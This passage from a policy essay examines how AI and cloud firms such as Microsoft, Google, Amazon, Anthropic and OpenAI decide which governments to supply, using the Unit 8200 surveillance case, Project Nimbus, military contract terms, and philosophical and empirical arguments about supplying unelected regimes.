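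Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never known of the surveillance. The Israeli military first said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication it added that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later findings.

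On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, noting that its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators used only Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, because the company had promised customers it would not look at their content. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told staff on 25 September that these records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including that Israel's Ministry of Defense used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI products. The rest of the relationship, including cybersecurity work, continued.

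Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that this was the first known case since the war began of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military. The withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance. Within days of the August article, the unit appeared to have moved its data out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

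The case shows that a company can enforce a use restriction against a foreign elected government, but may need considerable outside help to do so. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which relied on sources who knew things that Microsoft's privacy promises had kept it from learning. Dropping those promises would be a poor remedy, because hospitals and opposition parties rely on them too. Human Rights Watch (2025), which wrote to Microsoft with five other groups the day after the announcement, argued that the company should have investigated much earlier. Years of reports on the occupation, it said, had given Microsoft ample reason to check this customer more closely than others. A supplier can make such checks before signing a contract, without reading anyone's files.

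Microsoft has since moved in this direction. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, left the findings unchanged but promised closer review of national security contracts before signature, a channel for anonymous staff concerns, and a review of how the company manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. The clearance review may be the most telling, because if local employees hold secrets they are not allowed to share with headquarters, headquarters can be unaware of something the company's own staff know. Some of the Microsoft engineers on the project were former members of Unit 8200, and The Decoder (2026) noted a Guardian report that investigators had also examined whether Israeli staff felt divided loyalties.

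Microsoft also lost business because of the enforcement. By May 2026, Israeli defence units had reportedly moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft and the ministry both reportedly wanted to renew their contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale. Microsoft's country manager in Israel left that month after an inquiry into whether the local office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. In August, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) described more civilian ministries moving to Amazon and Google.

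### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google had accepted terms that Microsoft had not. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government for an initial seven years. The main account of its terms is an October 2025 investigation, republished by The Wire, that drew on Israeli Finance Ministry documents leaked to the Guardian, including a final version of the contract.

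According to these documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service, and they face heavy financial penalties if they try. A ministry analysis concluded that Israel could use any service as long as it did not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials had wanted protection against foreign court rulings and against the companies giving in to their employees or shareholders. Accepting the terms reportedly helped the two companies beat Microsoft.

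A second term applies if a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company must then send a coded payment within 24 hours. The sum is based on the country's dialling code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States and 3,900 would mean Italy. The officials recognised that their demands "might collide" with American law. A supplier that deferred to Israel on this term could therefore be defying the courts of another elected government, possibly its own.

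The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) described an internal Google assessment from about three months before the Nimbus contract was awarded. Google expected up to $3.3 billion in revenue from an Israeli data centre between 2023 and 2027. It also expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the service, and warned that customers might use it in ways linked to human rights violations in the West Bank. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired, advised the company to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. By 2022 Israel's Ministry of Defense had access to the full range of Google's cloud AI tools. According to a later internal report, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

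The companies dispute the overall account of the deal more than its reported terms. Google has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, and that Israel must follow its acceptable use policy. It called any suggestion that it evades its legal obligations categorically wrong, but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said that it has no procedures for getting round confidentiality orders and cannot see into customers' workloads. Israel's Finance Ministry said that the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless, and that the agreements were confidential. In these replies, neither the companies nor the ministry denied the reported ban on restricting Israeli use. A Finance Ministry lawyer described a similar restriction in public in 2021, when he was asked whether the companies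 could shut off service and said that under the tender "the answer is no".

The Nimbus terms resemble the "all lawful uses" terms that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, since in both cases the buyer's own law limits how it can use the technology. The Nimbus terms go further because the suppliers also promised not to withdraw. A company that defers to a government case by case can stop when the facts change. Google and Amazon signed two years before the Gaza war, and their promise binds them to whatever governments Israelis elect while the contract lasts. Such a promise is hard to justify as respect for voters, who had not yet chosen most of those governments when the companies signed.

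The promise also does not settle what the companies may owe under other countries' laws. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer who reviewed parts of Google's assessment for The Intercept, said that a case against a supplier could depend on whether it knew or should have known that its software might contribute to serious crimes. Almost no court has ruled on such a claim against a software company. In such a case, a supplier that had recorded the risk and its own inability to monitor it would have a harder time defending itself.

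### Limits that protect only the home population

Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance covers civilians anywhere, so it could apply to Palestinians. The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI sought from the US Department of War are narrower.

| Supplier and customer | Whom the surveillance limit protects | What the buyer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, standard terms for all customers | Civilians in every country | Surveillance that falls short of "mass" |
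| Anthropic, terms for the US military | Americans | Lawful foreign intelligence |
| OpenAI, contract with the US military | "U.S. persons and nationals" | All other lawful purposes |
| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus as reported | Nobody, beyond what Israeli law provides | Anything lawful in Israel, except infringing copyright or reselling |

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which first quoted a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. After critics called this vague, the company added a ban on intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including through data bought from brokers. It also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) thought the company's shifting statements that week raised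 further doubts about how far it would go for the government. Tech Policy Press asked what words like "intentionally" and "deliberate" mean for Americans whose records happen to be in a large dataset that analysts are searching for something else.

People who are not Americans get no such protection from the contract. American surveillance law generally counts citizens and permanent residents as US persons, so the limit would not cover the foreign student in the previous section's example even if she lived in Ohio. Her mother abroad has even less protection. The contract requires intelligence work to have a defined foreign intelligence purpose, but that purpose may be to collect information about the mother's own government or employer.

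When someone posted Anthropic's February 2026 statement of its limits on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader from outside the United States asked whether the company thought mass surveillance of non-Americans was fine. Spying on foreign armies and governments is normal for states, and a company could hardly serve an intelligence agency while forbidding it. But that justifies only targeted foreign intelligence, not sorting a whole population's messages.

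Suppose Britain's Ministry of Defence asked OpenAI for the terms it gave the Pentagon. If those terms limit domestic surveillance because it threatens elections, the British version should protect people in Britain and permit foreign intelligence under British law. The contract would then allow the ministry to use the model to surveil Americans. OpenAI might well object and add Americans to the protected group. But protecting elections would then no longer explain the limit, because Americans would be protected from every customer and Britons only from their own government.

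Even the symmetrical version has a gap, because allied intelligence services share what they learn. If each ally's contract protects only its own population, Britain and the United States could each analyse the other's population and exchange the results without breaking their suppliers' terms. National law might forbid the exchange, but the contracts would add no further protection.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the constitution's protection of private telecommunications covers foreigners abroad when the German foreign intelligence service monitors them. A German contract that permits "all lawful purposes" would therefore give the student's mother more protection than an American contract with the same term. On surveillance of foreigners abroad, the courts give a developer more reason to defer to the German government than to the American one.

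The most defensible term seems to be one that allows every elected customer to use the model for targeted foreign intelligence but not for bulk analysis of any civilian population. Someone would still have to decide where "bulk" begins, as Luckey complained, and some signals intelligence agencies would refuse to sign. But a developer could offer the same term in London, Berlin and Washington without having to explain to any of those governments why its citizens get less protection than another country's.

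### NATO

On 3 March, days after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Yim (2026) reported in *OpenAI looking at contract with NATO, source says* that the company was considering a contract to put its technology on NATO's unclassified networks. Altman had told staff that the contract would cover all of NATO's classified networks, but a spokeswoman corrected him. Techzine noted that the talks might end without a contract.

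American wording would fit NATO badly. The alliance has 32 members but no electorate or population of its own, so a ban on "domestic" surveillance would have to list the people it protects. If OpenAI copied its Pentagon terms, they would bar an analyst at NATO headquarters in Belgium from using the model to monitor Americans but not Belgians. The deference claim is also less direct, because NATO answers to voters only through its member governments. A Belgian who objects to what a NATO command does with a model can vote out only one of the 32 governments. But the members decide by consensus, so that government could in principle block a use its voters would not accept. This may be better protection than foreigners usually have, though it does not extend to people outside the alliance.

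### The case for suppliers that cannot walk away

The Israeli officials who drafted Nimbus had a serious argument that a country running its defences on a foreign company's machines depends on that company in wartime, and that a newspaper article or a staff protest abroad may lead the company to withdraw. One of the leaked documents described the fear that suppliers might "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* similarly described Microsoft's inquiry as one drawback of Israel's building its defence systems on the clouds of global software companies.

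The complaint about unelected executives is in one way stronger abroad than in the United States. Congress can regulate Anthropic, but Israel's parliament has little power over a board in Washington state. Israelis can vote out a defence minister who misuses a model, but not the people who switched it off. An American supplier is also subject to American orders. In June 2026, the US government cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models, including those in allied countries.

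Some Europeans conclude instead that legislatures should set the limits, so that nobody has to rely on a company's goodwill. The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026) made this argument, citing the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses outright. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry buying a frontier model would mostly be subject to national law and whatever terms its supplier had kept.

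Buyers do need reliable service, but that need justifies weaker guarantees than the Nimbus terms. A buyer can ask for precise restrictions, a warning before any cut-off and time to move its systems. Microsoft let the ministry argue that its use complied, and disabled particular subscriptions rather than the whole account. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A state that finds even this too risky can buy its own servers. One source familiar with Unit 8200's project said that doing so would have cost significantly less than using Microsoft's. Frontier models are harder to replace than storage, so a buyer has more reason to negotiate a long notice period for them.

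The strength of the argument from self-government also depends on how the technology is used. If a supplier withdrew the software that protects Israeli hospitals from hackers, it would be interfering with how Israelis protect themselves, and it would need a very strong reason. Israelis also have a stake in the archive of Palestinian calls, since it may prevent attacks on them, but the people whose calls it holds bear nearly all of the harm and had no part in choosing the government that built it. When Microsoft withdrew its services, Israelis remained as free as before to decide how to govern themselves, though their army had to find another company to store the calls.

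## Governments nobody elected: the arguments for and against supplying them

A developer that owes an unelected government no deference may still sell it a model, but the developer then has to judge each use for itself. If an elected government wants bulk analysis, the developer can ask whether voters, courts or legislators have settled the matter, but an unelected government seldom offers anything comparable.

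Suppose the health ministry of the unelected government from the earlier example wants a model that reads chest X-rays, its education ministry wants a tutor for secondary schools, and its interior ministry wants the tool that sorts residents' messages. The developer could refuse all three, supply only the hospitals and schools, or supply everything. It could justify supplying everything on the grounds that a Chinese company otherwise would, or that outsiders should respect how another country governs itself.

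### Refusal

The case for refusing resembles the case against arming dictators. In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015), the political philosopher James Christensen begins by defending the arms trade on the grounds that everyone has a right to physical safety, states need weapons to protect it, and some states cannot make adequate weapons themselves. But a regime that kills or tortures its citizens violates that same right, and anyone who arms it becomes complicit. Christensen concludes that states must not sell weapons to such regimes or allow their companies to do so.

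Christensen's main example is Uzbekistan, one of the governments that received more US weapons after the September 2001 attacks in return for help against terrorism. In 2006 the US State Department reported that torture there was systematic. Christensen lists four ways in which weapons contribute to such abuse. They give the security forces tools, strengthen the state against dissidents, strengthen it against foreigners who might intervene, and show that cooperation does not depend on respect for rights. The message-sorting tool would contribute in at least three of these ways, while the X-ray model would contribute only in the last, and weakly.

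The developer's home government might want the interior ministry to have the tool anyway, because its police also hunt terrorists who threaten Americans. Christensen replies that arming a hated regime may create more terrorists, that citizens have a right to adequate security rather than the greatest possible security, and that a state should first look for other ways to provide it. His strongest reply is that a duty to protect someone covers only permissible means. A mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying child, even though this would save one life for the one it took. Similarly, it would be wrong to protect Americans by helping a foreign police force torture people.

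This is a strong argument against supplying the interior ministry of a regime like Uzbekistan's. It does not support refusing every unelected government, because Christensen's category is oppressive regimes, which would include some elected governments and might not include every unelected one. It also does not justify refusing to supply the hospitals. To justify that, a supporter of complete refusal has to claim that AI strengthens rulers against the people they rule, whichever ministry buys it.

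### Evidence from facial recognition

The best evidence on that claim comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied an older technology, facial recognition, in China. It took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and matched them by place and date with government purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies. Police and other security agencies were the buyers in 28,023 of the contracts.

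They first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures vary, security purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other local change might have caused both, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only unrest they could predict from the weather, such as thunder on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

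It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest, and tested whether it had less effect where the police already owned more AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and police AI combined with surveillance cameras cut it by at least half. AI bought by bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, had no detectable effect.

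People controlled the amount of AI but not the weather, so prefectures with more AI may have differed in other ways. The main estimate is also fairly imprecise. The researchers measured unrest rather than arrests, so they could not tell how much of the fall in unrest came from detention and how much from fear. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

Exports are more relevant to a foreign supplier. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. Compared with its other advanced exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell this technology to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also tended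 to buy more from China, but not from the United States, in years of unrest.

Beraja and colleagues found that election quality fell more between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The decline was about as large among buyers of American technology, though that estimate was less certain, so an American supplier cannot assume that its sales are harmless. The researchers do not claim that the technology caused the decline, since rulers who want more control may buy cameras and rig elections at the same time. Only one of 21 countries that bought heavily during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, against five of 23 that bought less, but these are too few countries to support a firm conclusion. The study also groups weak democracies with autocracies, so its findings are not specific to governments nobody elected.

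Facial recognition can match a face to a name, but a frontier model can also read what the person writes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who never say so openly. If he is right, the older figures probably understate how much newer tools can help a police force. But they are not evidence that AI in hospitals and schools does the same.

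### Civil uses only

The finding about hospitals and schools is the best evidence for supplying civil uses and barring security ones. There is also a moral argument for this policy. A patient with tuberculosis did not choose her rulers, and refusing her hospital a better way to read X-rays punishes her for something she cannot change. Better hospitals may make the rulers more popular and free up money for the police, but vaccines and grain may do the same, and few people would withhold those.

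But a ministry's name is a poor guide to how its purchases will be used. The State Department reported that authorities in Uzbekistan forced some human rights activists into psychiatric treatment, which is formally a health service. Chinese contracts for "smart city" management sound civil, but Beraja and colleagues counted them as security purchases. Their trade study also included sales to private companies, because many of these companies were working for governments.

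The school tutor is a harder case than the X-ray model. Amodei worries about an AI agent that gets to know a person over years and uses what it learns to shape all their opinions. A tutor that teaches every teenager the official history for six years would come close to this. A developer could supply a tutor for mathematics and foreign languages but not for history and civics, though the ministry might not accept those terms.

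Some security uses also protect the public. In *Arming the Outlaws* (2019), Christensen considers the argument that even an outlaw state, one that oppresses its people or attacks others, can have legitimate security interests, because weapons may let it fend off aggressors in a way that benefits its citizens. A tool that finds software flaws in the country's power stations looks acceptable on these grounds. But the same tool may find flaws in a journalist's phone, so the developer would have to limit which systems the tool could examine.

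The line is harder to enforce for a frontier model than for facial recognition. An official with general access to a model can use it to analyze both X-ray reports and intercepted messages. A developer can reduce this risk by selling a product that accepts only chest images and returns only a diagnosis. It can also run the model on its own machines, where it can check for misuse and cut off access, although checking may mean looking at patients' records.

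Christensen makes a related point about arming rebels. A state that lends its air force to a rebellion can call the planes home if the rebels start killing civilians, but it cannot get back the guns it has given them. He imagines future weapons that the donor could destroy remotely. Remote access to a model already gives the developer much the same control, while a copy of the weights is more like the guns. The developer can therefore maintain the civil line for a narrow product that it runs itself. If the government holds the weights or controls the machines, the developer has little more than the government's promise. The American data-centre deals with the United Arab Emirates raise this problem on a large scale.

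### Supplying because a rival would

The interior ministry may reply that it will buy from a Chinese company instead. Politicians often defend arms sales this way. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that the sale is permissible because it leaves the regime's victims no worse off than they would otherwise be. He thinks the argument often fails because the sale often makes them worse off.

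The argument works only if a rival is willing to sell a product that is about as good for the same task, about as soon and at about the same price. The developer's refusal must also have no effect on what other sellers do.

A government refused facial recognition can easily find another supplier, because companies in 36 countries have exported it. For frontier models, whether a rival could replace an American supplier depends on the task. Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI, and anyone can download the models that Chinese companies publish. Transcribing and sorting messages does not need the best model, so a refusal might make little difference to the interior ministry. Breaking into a well-protected phone may need a model close to the frontier, and if so, a refusal would matter more. In either case, a ministry that prefers the American product presumably has a reason,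 such as quality or price, and would then lose something by going elsewhere.

Christensen adds that an extra seller drives down the price, so the regime can afford more. He admits that lower prices also reduce what rival exporters earn, which weakens this point. He also argues that a country which sells to a regime gives up any chance of persuading others not to. Each seller can use the others as its excuse until one of them stops selling.

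Supporters of American sales often say that refusing to sell hands the market to China. The trade study provides limited support for this argument. Of the 23 American companies in the data, three (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had banned some of these sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018. The bans do not explain the pattern of exports, because when Beraja and colleagues looked only at deals from before 2018, China still favoured autocracies and weak democracies, and American exports leaned, if anything, further towards mature democracies. The same result shows that Chinese companies were willing to sell regardless of what American companies did, so the supporters are partly right that rivals will supply buyers the Americans refuse.

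A better version of the argument is that an American company would attach conditions that a Chinese one would not. This could justify selling the ministry a tool with real limits, such as searches only for named suspects, if the developer can see how officials use it and enforces those limits. It does not justify an unrestricted sale, because the American tool would then be no safer than the Chinese one. Christensen doubts that suppliers gain much influence over how a regime treats people. Even if a regime would treat people better in return for something, he thinks weapons are among the worst things to offer.

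The argument also holds only if the result is all that matters, but a person who buys a stolen bicycle wrongs its owner even if someone else would have bought it.

### Whose money pays for the model

Leif Wenar argues in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (2008) that consumers buy stolen goods every day, because some of the raw materials in petrol, phones and jewellery were taken by stealth or force from very poor people. International trade lets whoever controls a territory sell its resources. Wenar thinks a country's resources belong to its people, so an autocrat who seizes the oil fields has no more right to sell the oil than a thief has to sell a stolen bicycle.

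In an AI sale, the autocrat is the buyer instead of the seller. If the oil was not his to sell, the money he got for it belongs to the country's people, and a developer that accepts it is receiving their money. It therefore matters a great deal what he buys. The people get something back if he buys the X-ray model, but if he buys the message-sorting tool, their money pays for a system to watch them.

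This argument does not cover every unelected government. *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound's introduction to a debate on Wenar's proposal, describes it as applying to the world's most illiberal regimes. The argument is also weaker where a government is funded mainly by taxes and most people accept its right to collect them. Wenar's remedies are mostly for governments and courts to carry out. *Property rights and the resource curse*, Wisor's reply to Wenar, describes them as including bans on imports from certain countries and lawsuits against companies that do business there. A single developer that turns down a contract avoids taking the money but does not recover it for anyone.

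### Self-determination without elections

Michael Walzer thinks foreigners should usually presume that a government is legitimate, whereas Wenar's argument treats some rulers as thieves. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), Walzer defends his view that states may not invade one another merely to replace a bad government. He argues that outsiders know too little about another people's history and loyalties, so they must presume a certain "fit" between the community and its government. Even when a government is illegitimate at home and its people have every right to rebel, foreigners may still have to treat it as legitimate. They may drop this presumption in a few cases, such as massacre, enslavement or the expulsion of very large numbers of people, but not for ordinary oppression.

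Walzer imagines an Algeria whose revolution has produced a harsh religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. He supposes that the Swedish government has a chemical that, if put in Algerians' water, would painlessly turn them all into Swedish-style social democrats. Walzer much prefers Swedish politics but is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical, because Algerians' own religion and politics have value for them.

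Walzer's argument gives an unelected government a claim that foreigners leave it alone, but that doesn't mean a developer should supply Algeria's interior ministry. Walzer was writing about invasion, and he says that he does not mean to rule out every use of diplomatic and economic pressure. Declining a contract is far milder than an economic boycott.

Walzer's discussion of revolutions even counts against equipping an unelected government. He doubts that rebels can show they have majority support until they are past the point of needing foreign help. All they need then, he writes, is "that there be no help for the government". A foreign company that sells the government a tool for finding rebels helps one side in a struggle that Walzer wants the country's own people to settle.

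Walzer was answering four critics who thought his theory protected tyrants. One of them, Gerald Doppelt, objected that if the outcome of a civil war reflects only which side has more military force, there is little reason to call it self-determination. Walzer replied that soldiers and policemen come from families and villages, and will not fight for long unless the regime has some social support. He inferred that if a government survives a serious revolt, some of its people must support it.

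AI weakens that inference, because the fewer people a ruler needs, the less a foreigner can infer from his survival about what the country wants. Amodei argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often limit how inhumane they are willing to be, whereas machines would not. There is a small sign of this shift in the Chinese data. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. These forces still employed a great many people.

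In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argues that liberal peoples should accept some societies without liberal democracy as equal members of the international community. These "decent" peoples do not attack others, respect a short list of human rights, and consult the different groups in their society before making decisions. Their officials must take dissent seriously and answer it. Rawls calls a government that respects human rights but consults nobody a "benevolent absolutism". It has a right not to be attacked, but it lacks equal standing.

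A developer could use Rawls's test to decide which unelected governments to treat as ordinary customers. Few real governments clearly pass it, and Rawls had to invent a country, Kazanistan, as his example. His list of human rights does not mention privacy, so a decent people could perhaps adopt some surveillance. But it could hardly use the message-sorting tool to find and silence critics, because consultation depends on people being able to object. So even a government that passes the test has a much better claim to the X-ray model than to the message-sorting tool.

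### Amodei's ranking

Amodei is much less tolerant of autocracy than Walzer or Rawls. He suggests in his essay that people may no longer be able to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. He then ranks those who might misuse AI to seize or keep power by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression.

He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that compete in AI come second, non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. Most countries in the third group do not build frontier models, and he considers most of them less repressive than China. He worries that countries in this group could seize the data centres on their territory and use the AI inside for their own ends. He accepts in a footnote that such centres might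 help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them, but advises caution about very large ones where the rule of law is weaker.

He opposes any sale of chips, chip-making tools or data centres to China. He says that defending such sales as a way to spread American technology and help America win is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He wants to supply AI to the armies and intelligence services of the United States and its democratic allies, and says democracies should use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He thinks this rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He asks for great care with autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, rather than a ban, because they have legitimate uses in defending democracies.

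Sanders and Schneier's complaint about "nominal democracies" is one objection, since a government can hold elections and still ignore the rule. Amodei partly agrees, and says that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. His company also stands to gain from rules that hold back Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

Walzer's work suggests a deeper objection to Amodei, who wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. Walzer says his arguments rule out any attempt by outsiders to determine another country's constitution. Amodei could answer that he is defending democracies rather than designing Algeria's government, but an operation to weaken a regime from within can easily become an attempt to choose its successor.

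The ranking is also of limited use to a developer deciding on the three requests. Amodei mainly compares threats to the balance of power, and a small dictatorship that rents access to a model barely affects that balance. The message-sorting tool may still be the greatest danger of all to a dissident who lives there. His warning about data centres is more useful, because it also applies to the civil requests. If the developer ran the X-ray model from a large centre inside the country, the government could seize the machines and use them to sort messages.

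## How developers decide which states to supply

A foreign government that wants to buy a frontier model from Anthropic or OpenAI has to meet several rules, most of which the companies wrote for customers in general. The rules cover the customer's country, owners, and intended use, any special terms for governments, access to the strongest models, and where the model will run.

Suppose the unelected government discussed above owns 55 percent of the national phone company, and a Chinese equipment maker owns the other 45 percent. The phone company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions, a tool that finds security flaws in its network, and a filter that blocks text messages criticising the president. Both developers support the phone company's country.

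### The supported-country list

A supported-country list is a developer's published list of places where people may use its services. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to use its services only in listed places, and customers accept the terms electronically when they sign up. A state-owned company in a listed country can therefore start using the public service without anyone at Anthropic first considering who governs the country.

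In April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* listed many states that are not democracies. They included the monarchies of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman, the one-party states of Vietnam and Laos, Turkmenistan, and Equatorial Guinea, which one family has ruled since 1968.

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela off their lists of supported countries. These eight states share a long history of bad relations with Washington, and most have at some time been under heavy US sanctions. Form of government cannot explain the choice, since both companies list Vietnam, whose political system closely resembles China's. Bad relations with Washington don't explain every omission either. Kosovo holds competitive elections and is on very good terms with the United States, yet it appears on neither list.

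In June 2026, OpenAI supported thirteen more countries than Anthropic had in April, including Afghanistan, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Sudan, and Eritrea, which has never held a national election. Anthropic may be more cautious about the law, since the United States has sanctioned people or groups connected with most of the thirteen. A stricter view of dictatorship is a less likely explanation. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso, and Niger between 2020 and 2023, but of these three countries, Anthropic omits only Mali.

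OpenAI does not publish a list of excluded places, and neither company's list includes reasons for particular countries. OpenAI marks Ukraine as supported "with certain exceptions", which probably refers to the Russian-occupied regions, where US sanctions apply.

The case for supplying hospitals under an unelected government also supports listing Saudi Arabia, because a listing covers everyone in the country. Removing the country would cut off a nurse in Riyadh as well as the interior ministry, and would probably hurt her more, since the ministry has the money to find another supplier. The same argument counts against excluding other countries. A Belarusian who opposes her government, for example, cannot lawfully use Claude or ChatGPT at home, although the developers presumably have no objection to her using them.

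A country list is a poor tool for deciding which governments to supply. A developer can use one to restrict where its customers live, but the list applies the same rule to a ministry and a nurse in the same city.

### Who owns the customer

Anthropic once required only an address in a supported country, so Chinese companies used Claude through subsidiaries incorporated outside China. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route with an ownership test, which treats a company as belonging to the country of whoever owns more than a set share of it.

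Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled through ownership from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. The US government has also used a 50 percent test. Anthropic's rule was apparently the first of its kind at a major American AI developer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Citing the Financial Times, the article names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as groups the rule might affect.

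Anthropic's main reason was that a company under Chinese control may have a legal duty to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. Its subsidiaries might build products that end up serving an adversary's military. They might also train rival models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, and compete with companies from the United States and allied countries.

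The rule cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an executive cited in Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). This is some evidence that the company was serious, though it also had a commercial interest in making distillation harder.

The concern about legal duties applies to more companies than the rule excludes. The phone company in the example may be just as unable to refuse its own country's security service, but Anthropic would accept it because the rule excludes only companies with owners in unsupported places. Democracies can impose such duties too, and the US government threatened to compel Anthropic itself under the Defense Production Act. But an American company can challenge its government in court and sometimes win, which is far less likely for a company in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia.

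Anthropic's announcement refers to "adversarial nations like China" in one paragraph and "authoritarian regions like China" in the next. China fits both descriptions, but many states fit only the second. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) similarly described the company as widening its restrictions on "authoritarian" regimes, though the change did not affect customers owned by most such regimes.

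The rule's results can look odd given the company's stated commitment to advancing "democratic interests". Volvo Cars is based in Sweden, but the Chinese group Geely owns most of it, so the rule as written bars it from using Claude. Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, appears to be allowed to use it. A supporter of the rule could reasonably argue on national security grounds that Beijing can put pressure on Geely, and that China is a much more dangerous rival than Saudi Arabia. But that argument has little to do with whether a customer's owners answer to voters.

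The government's 55 percent stake in the phone company does not matter, because the government is in a supported country. The 45 percent Chinese stake is below the threshold, but Anthropic might still conclude that the company was under Chinese control if the equipment maker could appoint the chief executive or veto large decisions. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic would weigh such powers.

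Longer chains of ownership raise a related difficulty. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a firm in Malaysia. The Chinese company can outvote everyone else at both levels, so a test of control should cover the Malaysian firm. But multiplying the shares gives an indirect stake of only 36 percent, so a test based on that figure would not cover it. The word "indirectly" doesn't specify which method applies.

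Anthropic has not explained how it checks ownership. Its commercial terms require customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service, but this relies on customers answering truthfully.

Anthropic admits in its prospectus that third parties have circumvented its controls and that its compliance measures have not always worked, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). It has also voluntarily disclosed some noncompliance. The prospectus describes a Chinese state-backed group that manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets. Anthropic concluded this in September 2025, the month it announced the ownership rule. The rule probably works best against large, law-abiding companies such as Volvo and worst against the intelligence services that Anthropic cites as the reason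 for it.

### Use restrictions that apply to everyone

A customer that passes these two tests may use the public service for anything the developer's general policy permits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses Claude, including through a cloud provider or reseller. It forbids using Claude to develop weapons, to track people through their communications or movements without their consent, to identify content to censor on behalf of a government, or to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute.

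By default, these bans apply equally to the police in Denmark and in Turkmenistan. They also cover the message-sorting tool from the earlier example, because the policy rules out tracking people by analysing previously collected communications as well as by watching them live. Under the general policy, Anthropic would refuse that tool to all three governments, whether or not they were elected.

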